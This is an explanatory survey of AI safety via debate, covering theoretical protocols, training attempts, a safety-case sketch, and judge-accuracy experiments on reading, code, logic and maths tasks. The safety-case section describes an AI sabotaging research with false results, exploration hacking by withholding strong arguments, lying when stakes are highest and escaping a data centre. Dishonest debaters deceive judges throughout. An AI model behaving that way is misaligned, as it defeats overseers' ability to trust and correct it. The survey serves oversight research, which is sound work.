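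She then defends both statements in a similar way, using new statements she is unsure about. Each repetition doubles the number of statements but leaves exactly one false, so an argument with ten levels ends in 1,024 statements, of which 1,023 are true.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build an argument like this for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments did not look much better. When they had worked out less than half of each of two honest arguments, each already had about thirty claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim for the honest side to win. Their evidence comes from only a few people and a small set of puzzles. A reader who asked whether other experts could find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The tactic was also less clearly useful in free-text debates, because a dishonest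 debater had easier tricks.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that, because of this problem, a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would probably expose a mistake. That can happen if the argument is short, or if its conclusion would hold unless many of its steps were wrong. In complexity theory terms, the class of problems a judge can decide shrinks from NEXP to MA, which is roughly the problems that have a proof short enough for a debater to write out in full and for a judge to check quickly with a small chance of error. Experts know many things that they could not prove to a layperson in this way. A physicist may be rightly confident in an answer because of long experience with similar problems, yet have no short argument that someone without that experience could check.

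### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) deals with obfuscation by requiring every step of an argument to be written down. One debater, Alice, solves the problem and records all her reasoning in a form that a person could check. The other, Bob, names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If there is a mistake, Bob can find it by examining every step, and if there isn't, any step he names will pass the check.

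Let *T* be the time an AI would need to solve the problem without having to convince anyone. The honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, which is not much more than solving the problem takes. The number of human judgements stays constant however large *T* becomes. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The theorem also covers human judges who do not always give the same answer to the same question. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because it saves effort for both the honest debater and the judge.

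The paper's example is a model that drafts a legal contract. One misplaced comma can cost a company millions, so every passage matters, but paying lawyers to read each draft during training would be far too expensive. In a debate, the opposing model reads the whole contract, and a person considers only a few sentences, however long the contract is.

This also defeats Alice's claim about RSA-2048. To show that the number is prime by trying every possible divisor, she would have to write out about 2¹⁰²⁴ divisions. Bob can write out his whole calculation, which takes only a few thousand multiplications.

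The guarantee depends on two strong assumptions. The debaters must be able to predict how people would judge any step, although they may lie about it. There must also be a complete written argument that careful people could check given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that such an argument can be far too long to write even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

 

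*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains the alternative, in which the debaters break the problem into simpler parts and explore only one path through the full argument. They then don't have to write it all out, but a mistake may again lie off the path they explore.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the debate together, that a judge must read to be sure of the right verdict. For a computation of a million steps, the judge needs 23 bits, 20 to identify a step (2²⁰ is just over a million) and three to check it. They prove that for every problem in PSPACE, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

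The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads 20 bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can take account of only about a million places across all possible readings, so 20 bits would not be enough if the answer could depend on any of two million. Letting the judge choose places at random saves at most about three bits.

However, some bits take much more human judgement to check than others. One bit might record the result of a multiplication, and another whether a contract clause is fair, which could take a lawyer an afternoon to decide. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether reading so few bits would be enough if the debaters had limited computing power, or if each check required a person's opinion.

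### Letting the opponent be unsure

Bob lost the debate about RSA-2048 because the rules made him choose a faulty statement. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes rules under which he only has to say how likely each statement is to be true. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely he thinks a "yes" is.
2. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them.
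3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They break down that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. For simplicity, suppose a person judges that subclaim immediately, and Alice's reward is its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false) minus Bob's probability. Nine times in ten she gains 0.1, and one time in ten she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. A mistake hidden from both debaters therefore no longer helps her. To gain on average, she would need to know something about the subclaims that Bob's probabilities don't already reflect.

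In the full protocol, a person judges only the last subclaim. Before that, the protocol tests whether Bob's probabilities are consistent. Suppose he gives a claim 90%, then gives its parts probabilities that make it only 50% likely. Alice gains on average if she said that 90% was too high, and Bob loses whatever she gains. The stakes rise each round, so Bob cannot gain from a false estimate early on and then correct it later for a smaller loss. Alice also receives a small reward at the start if a random draw, made with Bob's opening probability, matches her answer. When Bob's estimates are good, her average reward from this draw rises with how often she is right.

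Bob could abuse these rules by doubting every step a little. If Alice's sound argument has a hundred necessary steps, he can give each one a 99% chance of being true and still claim the conclusion is probably or even certainly false. Each estimate is nearly right, so Alice gains little by challenging any one of them. The protocol therefore works for honest provers only if their arguments are stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with a probability of at most *ε* changes the conclusion with a probability of at most *ρε*, for every *ε*.

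Suppose that 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies support it. The claim fails only if at least 15 of the 60, or one in four, are wrong, so *ρ* is 4. For the hundred-step argument, *ρ* is 100, because an error in any one step would overturn it. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable in this sense, while conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence can be stable. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters might prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and debate the rest.

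If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true answer, she may lose. This limits the protocol's usefulness but does not help her win with a false answer. An honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer all its subclaims earns an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is the number of rounds. If an Alice is right only 80% of the time, some estimator can hold her average to about 80% of that amount. With *ρ* = 4 and five rounds, the full amount is 1/4,096, so training would have to detect a very small difference in reward.

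The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but not how to train one. It constructs Bob's strategy using a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody could run that procedure on a truly hard question. The proof's bound on Bob's size also contains the factor 2³*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round.

The exponent is 3*q*, so for ten subclaims the factor is 2³⁰, about a billion, and ninety studies at once would be infeasible. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so the wrong side can still win some debates.

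The original 2025 theorem contained an error, which three new co-authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found and fixed. The July 2026 version corrects the definition of stability, which now uses the probability of each subclaim on its own rather than its probability given the others.

They and Brown-Cohen have since designed a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which Alice says which subclaims are true. Bob can then show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he computes from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

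Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support some assumption, when no more than half do. At least a quarter of the papers she lists must then not support it. If Bob picks a paper from her list at random, he has at least a one in four chance of catching her, even if he doesn't know which papers are false examples. If she claims that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption, a single error would reverse the majority, so Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to errors.

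Over five rounds with *ρ* = 4, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1 in 1,024, and about 4,700 repeated debates would catch it 99% of the time. By comparison, an exhaustive search would have to examine more than nine billion final subclaims if every claim had 99 parts. The new protocol also gives stronger guarantees. Honesty is the best strategy on each individual question, and Bob's method works whatever Alice does, whereas his best strategy under prover–estimator debate depended on hers.

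Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can obtain verdicts but cannot use knowledge of how people reach them. For an argument with a thousand necessary steps, Bob and the judge must together check on the order of a thousand steps. This limit also applies to doubly-efficient debate, in which Bob does nearly all the checking himself. Better rules alone therefore cannot greatly reduce the work of checking long, fragile arguments. That would require finding an additional property of human judgement, or of the debaters, that a protocol could use.

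### An attempt to train the two players

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover–estimator debate on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The prover had to break a claim such as "this is the correct answer" into parts, and the estimator gave probabilities for the parts. Both began as copies of the same one-billion-parameter Llama model, which is very small by current standards. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge.

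Guan and Hou followed the theory in letting the estimator adapt faster than the prover. They updated the estimator in every iteration, using the Brier score to bring its probabilities closer to the larger models' verdicts. They updated the prover only once every five iterations, by reinforcement learning.

Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, and in a sample debate its probabilities stayed close to 50% even though it could read the passage. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, so judging them did little to show whether the original answer was correct. Runs with models of three and eight billion parameters had similar problems, and the largest run took four days for 120 iterations.

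Guan and Hou describe the outcome as a collapse into degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the estimator's weaknesses. But they measured little change in the prover's behaviour from that of the original model, so it had probably not learned to exploit anything. They also argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, but their models were too small and their training too brief to distinguish the two.

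The result does not contradict the theorem, as Guan and Hou say. The theorem applies to an honest prover with stable arguments and an estimator that responds well to whatever the prover does, and the experiment had neither. The experiment also didn't test obfuscated arguments, because the debates were short and nobody planted hidden mistakes in them. It shows that rewards with good theoretical properties may give a real model almost nothing to learn from. A more informative experiment would start with models that can already break down a claim sensibly, and check that the estimator is well calibrated before training the prover against it.

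### What a safety case would still need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what one might look like for a system that does AI research inside the company that built it.

 

They consider the danger of sabotage, such as a system deliberately reporting false results. They imagine two copies of such a system. One answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. The other runs experiments in a data centre that is cut off from the outside for perhaps twelve hours, then sends back something like a research paper. The company resets the data centre afterwards.

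The company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to its best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong or dishonest answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the system is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate that many bad answers.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind. The theory of debate mainly supports the claim that good play means mostly honest answers, and only if the protocol prevents obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues expect prover–estimator debate to do this for stable questions. If many important research questions turn out to be unstable, the system would be less useful because the protocol would not answer them.

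Even with a perfect protocol, people, or a model that stands in for them, must judge the final subclaims correctly often enough. Debate cannot ensure this, and if the judges share a systematic error, training will reward it. The sketch therefore excludes questions that involve value judgements and covers only technical ones, where the authors expect such errors to be less common.

Training models through debate also doesn't ensure that they learn to debate well. A model might deliberately avoid certain strong arguments so that training never reinforces them, a behavior researchers call exploration hacking. If Bob never raises the objection that would expose Alice, her false answers keep winning, and the record of debates looks the same as if no objection existed. Developers could test for this by training Bob further while keeping Alice fixed. If her reward barely falls, the two are less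 likely to have left strong arguments unused. Buhl and colleagues offer several ideas like this, but say that nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee.

Once deployed, the system will get questions unlike those in training, so the company has to keep training it by debate during use. That helps only if mistakes do limited damage before the next round of training corrects them. If 1% of answers are bad, 500 questions produce about five bad ones. The company can probably tolerate these if each wastes a week of research, but not if a single one could let the system escape from the data centre. The company has to keep the stakes low through data centre security and its choice of tasks, since a debate-trained system that is honest 99% of the time could still lie when it would do the most damage.

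## Reading-comprehension debates in which the judge cannot see the text

Most experiments between 2022 and 2024 on whether debate helps a judge took their questions from QuALITY, the dataset that Guan and Hou later used for training. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built it to test how well language models understand long texts. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts of up to 6,000 words, mostly science-fiction stories from the 1950s to the 1970s.

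The question writers read each story in full. Five people then tried to answer each question in 45 seconds, which left time only to skim or search for a phrase, and others answered after reading the whole story. About half the questions count as hard, meaning that most of the hurried readers got them wrong and the careful readers got them right. Pang and colleagues gave a sample of the questions to new readers with no time limit, and the majority answer of three readers was right on 89% of the hard ones.

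### Why hide the story

For a debate, experimenters keep the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters read the story but the judge does not, and this information gap stands in for a gap in expertise. Nobody can yet test debate with AI systems that know far more than any human expert, but hiding the story lets the debaters know much more than the judge while the experimenters still know the answer. Fiction suits this purpose because general knowledge helps the judge little. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges began 91% of the debates by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

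A judge who cannot see the story cannot tell whether a debater is inventing the plot, so experimenters let debaters show verified quotations. In Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a program compares each quotation with the story, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and marks it as verified if the words match exactly. Judges are told to trust only verified quotations. A match proves that the words are in the story, but a debater can still take them out of context or draw a false conclusion from them.

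### Two studies that found no benefit

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested the simplest form of debate, with one argument for each answer and no replies. Fourteen experienced writers wrote arguments of up to 500 characters and picked one to three short passages from the story as support. They earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong.

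The judges were 194 online workers, who could look at the story for only 90 seconds. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, the story with the selected passages, or the story with passages and arguments. The passages helped, and the arguments had no clear effect. On the largest group of questions, about half of the total, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the passages and 71.7% with passages and arguments. Of 91 judges who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, in some cases after finding them misleading.

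Perhaps the arguments didn't help because nobody had answered them. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore hired ten writers to add a counter-argument to each side. The team also chose better judges, keeping the top 16 of 32 after a trial. Judges had five minutes per judgement and could abstain if unsure.

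The result was much the same. Judges who saw the story and passages without arguments were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, and abstained on the rest. Those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The differences were not statistically significant. When Parrish and colleagues changed the payments to favour abstaining unless judges were at least 75% sure, the error rates were almost equal, at 13.7% without arguments and 13.3% with them.

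One question from this study asks about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped a group of people. The correct answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer accurately quoted the ship saying that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and argued that this is typical of bounty hunters. The opposing writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge who cannot see the text cannot check this by searching for the term, and no quotation can prove that something is absent.

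### Skilled human debaters

Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from the judges. They recruited 19 people who were good at arguing, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. The participants took turns as debaters and judges. The study used only questions from the hard set that careful readers said needed more than a sentence or two of the story to answer.

In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, of which at most 250 could be quotations. The judge could ask questions, and had to state how likely each answer was to be correct before deciding whether to continue. A consultant working alone could write twice as much, so the judge could receive as much text per round as in a debate.

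A judge's score is log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability she finally gives to the correct answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds she requested. A judge who gives the correct answer 80% after two extra rounds scores −0.42. One who gives it 5% scores −4.32 before any deduction for extra rounds. Judges maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe and by stopping when they are unlikely to learn much from another round.

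Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates also ended sooner, after an average of 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies. A judge who said 50–50 at the start and stopped would have scored −1, so by this measure the consultancies were worse than no help, although the judges usually picked the right answer. Extra rounds lowered their scores, and so did sometimes being very confident in a wrong answer.

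The ten-point difference in accuracy is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The comparison was also not fully controlled, because the team introduced consultancy four months into a seven-month study, during which the group of debaters changed.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Human judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, though 163 sessions are too few to rule out a ten-point advantage for debate. But GPT-4 was a poor liar. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one. An opponent in a debate therefore had less deception to correct.

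### More persuasive models

Khan and colleagues improved language models' debates by choosing among several drafts of each argument. In their strongest version, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments for each turn, and a second copy, which could not see the story, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. This process did not use the correct answers. Each debate had three rounds. Debaters could write up to 150 words per round, and consultants up to 300. The consultants again argued for each answer equally often.

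Human judges were right in 88% of debates, close to the 89% accuracy that Pang and colleagues had measured for people who could read the text. Khan and colleagues think such readers would score higher on their own questions, because they kept only those that every careful reader had answered correctly. GPT-4-Turbo was right in 76% of debates as judge, compared with 92.5% when it could read the story.

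| Study | Debaters or consultant | Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. In the non-interactive debates, human judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

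To find out what happens as debaters improve, Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 versions of four language models. They rated the versions with the Elo system used in chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. The version with 16 drafts was rated 141 points above plain Claude 2.1, which corresponds to beating it about 69% of the time. Each version then debated a copy of itself on new questions, and the judge was more accurate when the version had a higher rating. All versions were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the stronger ones. With consultants, however, the judge was less accurate when the consultant was more persuasive.

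This supports the hope, expressed in 2018, that skill in debate helps honest debaters more than dishonest ones. It is only indirect evidence about training, because choosing the best of 16 drafts is a mild form of optimisation. The stronger debaters also used more verified quotations, so they may have succeeded as much by finding evidence as by arguing.

### Tasks with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues tested whether these results held on datasets other than QuALITY and in debates without a hidden text. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine datasets. In three of them, including QuALITY, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge, common misconceptions and questions about images, the judge and debaters had the same material. Both debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges for the text questions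 were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small Gemma 7B.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on both kinds of task. When the text was hidden, every judge except Gemma did better with debate than with no help. All four did best when they read the text themselves, which suggests that even a weak model gets more from the source than from what other models select from it.

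On the text tasks where the judge could see everything, debate had mixed results compared with direct judging. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate (*p* = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Kenton and colleagues give most weight to GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, since Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. A small gain for one of these two judges is weak support for debate. In earlier trials by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters also did not help GPT-4 or the weaker Claude 2 when the judge could see everything. More recent tests under this condition have found clear gains for some pairs of models and none for others.

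Judges also went wrong for different reasons. In Khan and colleagues' study, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong. Kenton and colleagues read 12 failed debates on logic questions, and in 11 the judge had made a logical mistake. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw, but the judge did not use the objection. A better debater can choose better quotations, but may be unable to help a judge who cannot follow a correct objection.

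### From no benefit to a clear one

Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons why they found a benefit when Parrish and colleagues had not. Their judges could ask questions, and their debates had no fixed length, so a debater always had to expect another reply. Their judges also learned about the story only from the debaters, whereas judges in the 2022 studies may have learned more by skimming the text than by reading the arguments.

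Later results suggest that debate length and judges' questions are less important. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. In debates of up to six rounds, model judges did best after one or two. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Both tests of length used model judges, so longer debates might still help people, who can follow up on an unanswered point.

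Debater skill probably explains some of the difference between the two studies with AI debaters. In Michael and colleagues' debates, GPT-4 used about a third as much new quoted material per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted was repeated. Khan and colleagues used a newer model and selected its best drafts. But lack of skill is a poor explanation for the 2022 results, because when Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of their writers' arguments and counter-arguments for quality, each type averaged more than 7 out of 10.

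The baseline had also changed, which may matter more than any feature of the debates. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who had passages and arguments with judges who had the same passages without the arguments. The later studies compared debate with no help or with a single consultant. If Parrish and colleagues had used the story alone as their baseline, they would also have seen a gain, from 68.0% to 71.7% on the largest group of questions. The studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Judges did better when they received evidence from the story, and the 2022 studies found no further benefit from adding arguments.

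### Evidence or argument

The improvement in these experiments might come from the quotations that debaters pass on rather than from the contest between them. Of 16 judges from the earlier debates who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which also uses debates with a hidden text, nevertheless describes the arrangement as forcing the judge to decide on the quality of the arguments alone.

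Khan and colleagues tested this directly with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. The judge was less accurate when debaters could only argue, and more accurate when they could only quote, than when they could do both. The arguments had helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because people find debates that include them easier to read, and because such debates are closer to how people use language models.

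The questions themselves may favour quotation. *L-Eval* (2023), which tests models on long texts, found that most of the QuALITY questions it includes could be solved by extracting paragraphs from the story. Michael and colleagues excluded questions that a sentence or two could settle, but a debater with several rounds can quote much more than that. Kenton and colleagues add that if extra rounds do not help, QuALITY may give debaters little reason to point out each other's mistakes, something central to the case for debate.

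However, the amount of evidence cannot be the whole explanation. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges saw more of the story with a human consultant (5.8% on average) than with human debaters (3.5% between them), yet they made more mistakes. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to produce that evidence. Debate can therefore help by changing which parts of the story the judge sees, even if the debaters never answer each other.

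Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of rebuttal. They tested double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither consultant has seen the other's. Double consultancy closed most of the gap in accuracy between ordinary consultancy and debate. On these questions, then, most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from hearing both sides rather than from rebuttal.

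The comparison with consultancy shows that a judge who depends on one expert, and cannot tell whether that expert is honest, is safer if a second expert argues the other side. It does not show how much of the judge's gain comes from the opponent and how much from having access to any expert. Khan and colleagues' human judges were 60% accurate without help, 78% with a consultant who was wrong half the time, and 88% with debate. The consultant alone accounts for 18 of the 28 points gained, although the 60% comes from a separate set of questions. For the model judge, the consultant added only 6 points and the opponent another 22.

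It also leaves open how debate compares with an adviser who is usually right. Kenton and colleagues tested this with open consultancy, counting only the sessions in which the model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On the tasks with a hidden text, the model chose correctly 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate overall with this consultant than in debates where one side defended the model's choice. Their accuracy came largely from agreeing with the consultant, which they did about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In the debates, judges caught many more of the model's mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers.

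## Debates over code, logic and mathematics with nothing hidden from the judge

When the judge can read everything the debaters can, debate can only help by improving how the judge checks that material. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with direct judging under this condition and found mixed results. A New York University project with human judges, described in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, did not get beyond two pilots. People who could not program chose which of two outputs a function would produce, while language models argued for the right or the wrong one. The team dropped the project, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus argued too poorly for wrong answers to easy questions.

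Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the models argue for their own conclusions. They used the proposer-and-critic format with a weaker model as judge, and the critic could agree with the proposer.

### The tasks and the four formats

For code, Elasky and colleagues used 976 problems from programming contests, where a program counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. For logic, they used the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid without error. A follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added more than 700 competition problems in mathematics.

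The judge always came from the same family of models as the debaters. The difference in ability was largest on the logic puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% by itself and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. On code, Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7% of the problems and its judge solved 65.2%.

The judge gave its verdict in four formats:

- **Answer alone:** the judge sees the problem and the proposer's answer, which amounts to direct judging.
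- **Consultancy:** the proposer also defends its answer in two speeches.
- **Answer and critique:** the judge sees the answer and the critic's opening statement, with no further speeches.
- **Full debate:** after the critic's opening, both models speak twice more. They write at the same time, so each can reply only to what the other wrote in earlier rounds.

Elasky and colleagues call the two short formats "opening-only" consultancy and debate. They reused the same answers across formats where possible, so that differences in verdicts would come from the arguments.

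### Scoring a judge who always agrees

The proposers were right more often than not, so a judge could reach a respectable accuracy by approving everything. To penalise this, Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1. It starts from two shares. Precision is the share of the answers the judge calls correct that really are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the judge calls correct. F1 combines them:

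F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A second F1 does the same for the verdict "incorrect", and macro-F1 is the average of the two.

In their example, a judge always agrees with a consultant that is right 60.8% of the time, so the judge's accuracy is also 60.8%. For the verdict "correct", precision is 0.608 and recall is 1, so F1 is 2 × 0.608 / 1.608, or 0.756. The judge never says "incorrect", so F1 for that verdict is 0, and the average of the two is 0.378. The example exaggerates what happened, since the real judge in that pairing, Opus 4.5, rejected some answers and scored 0.615 under consultancy.

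Julian Michael, who had run the earlier debates between people, objected that macro-F1 could favour debate over consultancy even if judges told right answers from wrong ones equally well in both. Suppose that half of all answers are correct and two judges guess at random. One says "correct" half the time and gets a macro-F1 of 0.50. The other says "correct" nine times in ten and gets about 0.40. Both are right half the time, so their scores differ only because of how often they say "correct". Consultancy makes judges say "correct" more often, which could lower their macro-F1 in the same way.

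Elasky and colleagues accepted the objection and calculated how much it mattered for the larger Qwen pair on code. The judge called 79.0% of answers correct after a debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Judges guessing at random at those rates would score 0.498 after debate and 0.487 after consultancy, so the difference in rates explains about one point of the fourteen-point gap. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 percentage points for this pair on code and by about 11 for both pairs on logic. The objection therefore doesn't overturn the result, although the gain looks smaller when measured by accuracy.

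### Where debate helped

These are the macro-F1 scores in all four formats:

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
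| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows. Most of the improvement on logic and code came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. With Gemini, for example, the judge wrongly accepted 18.3% of all answers after consultancy and 8.3% after debate. It wrongly rejected about 1% or less in both cases.

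Debate did less well when compared with giving the judge the answer alone. In mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 with the answer alone and 0.746 after a debate. The consultant had misled this judge, and debate only brought its score back to about the same level. The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, did worse on mathematics after a full debate than with the answer alone. Debate scored higher than both baselines in five rows. The gains were large on logic and on code for the larger Qwen pair, but for gpt-oss on code the margin over the answer alone was only 0.002.

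Debate's gain over consultancy on code also depended on the judge's instructions. The original instructions warned the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and told it to check the program by working through an example. The smaller Qwen judge sometimes reported nonexistent bugs in correct programs when given these instructions. When Elasky and colleagues removed these warnings, consultancy improved from 0.692 to 0.774 and debate hardly changed, which cut the gain from 14 points to about 7.

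The same team had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight*, from February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Showing the judge the answers without any arguments did at least as well as either. When both participants were wrong, judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible.

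Faulty benchmarks may explain part of the difference. On one set of programming tasks in the earlier work, judges accepted 90% of wrong answers after debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answers. Elasky and colleagues later reviewed all 1,140 tasks in that set and found problems in 57% of them. In one task, the instructions specified a daily series that included both the start and end dates, but the test required one day fewer, so a judge who approved a program that followed the instructions was marked wrong. The newer experiments use both cleaner tasks and a different format, so they don't show how much each change contributed.

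### A critic better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues explain the split on code and logic by two conditions. The critic has to tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can from the answer alone. The judge also has to check the critique and not just summarise it.

A critique helped the judge in one of the programming problems, which asked for a program that builds a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. Each point's subtree consists of that point and everything below it. The program rejected totals smaller than the number of points in the tree. Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples in the problem and approved the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is higher. With three points it is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the program would wrongly accept 3 and 4. The judge derived this limit for itself, tried a case that neither debater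 had run, and rejected the program, which had passed only four of the ten hidden tests.

In another problem, the gpt-oss judge was given an equally good objection and ignored it. The critic pointed out that the program failed when the input was zero, where the correct output is 1, although it wrongly said the program printed 0 instead of 4. The judge drew up a table of results in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for zero, which the program did not contain. It then approved the program with 99% confidence.

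To measure such behaviour, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read the judges' reasoning and record whether they had done any checking of their own. In the three pairings that benefited, judges had done so for at least 91% of their correct verdicts after a full debate. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking for 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after debate. For Qwen3-4B, the figure fell from 67% to 53%. No person verified these labels, though the drop for gpt-oss is too large to be due to chance in sampling.

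The judge checked less in two of the five pairings, and those were also the only two in which the critic was no better than the judge. The results therefore cannot show which of the two conditions matters more, or whether one would be enough.

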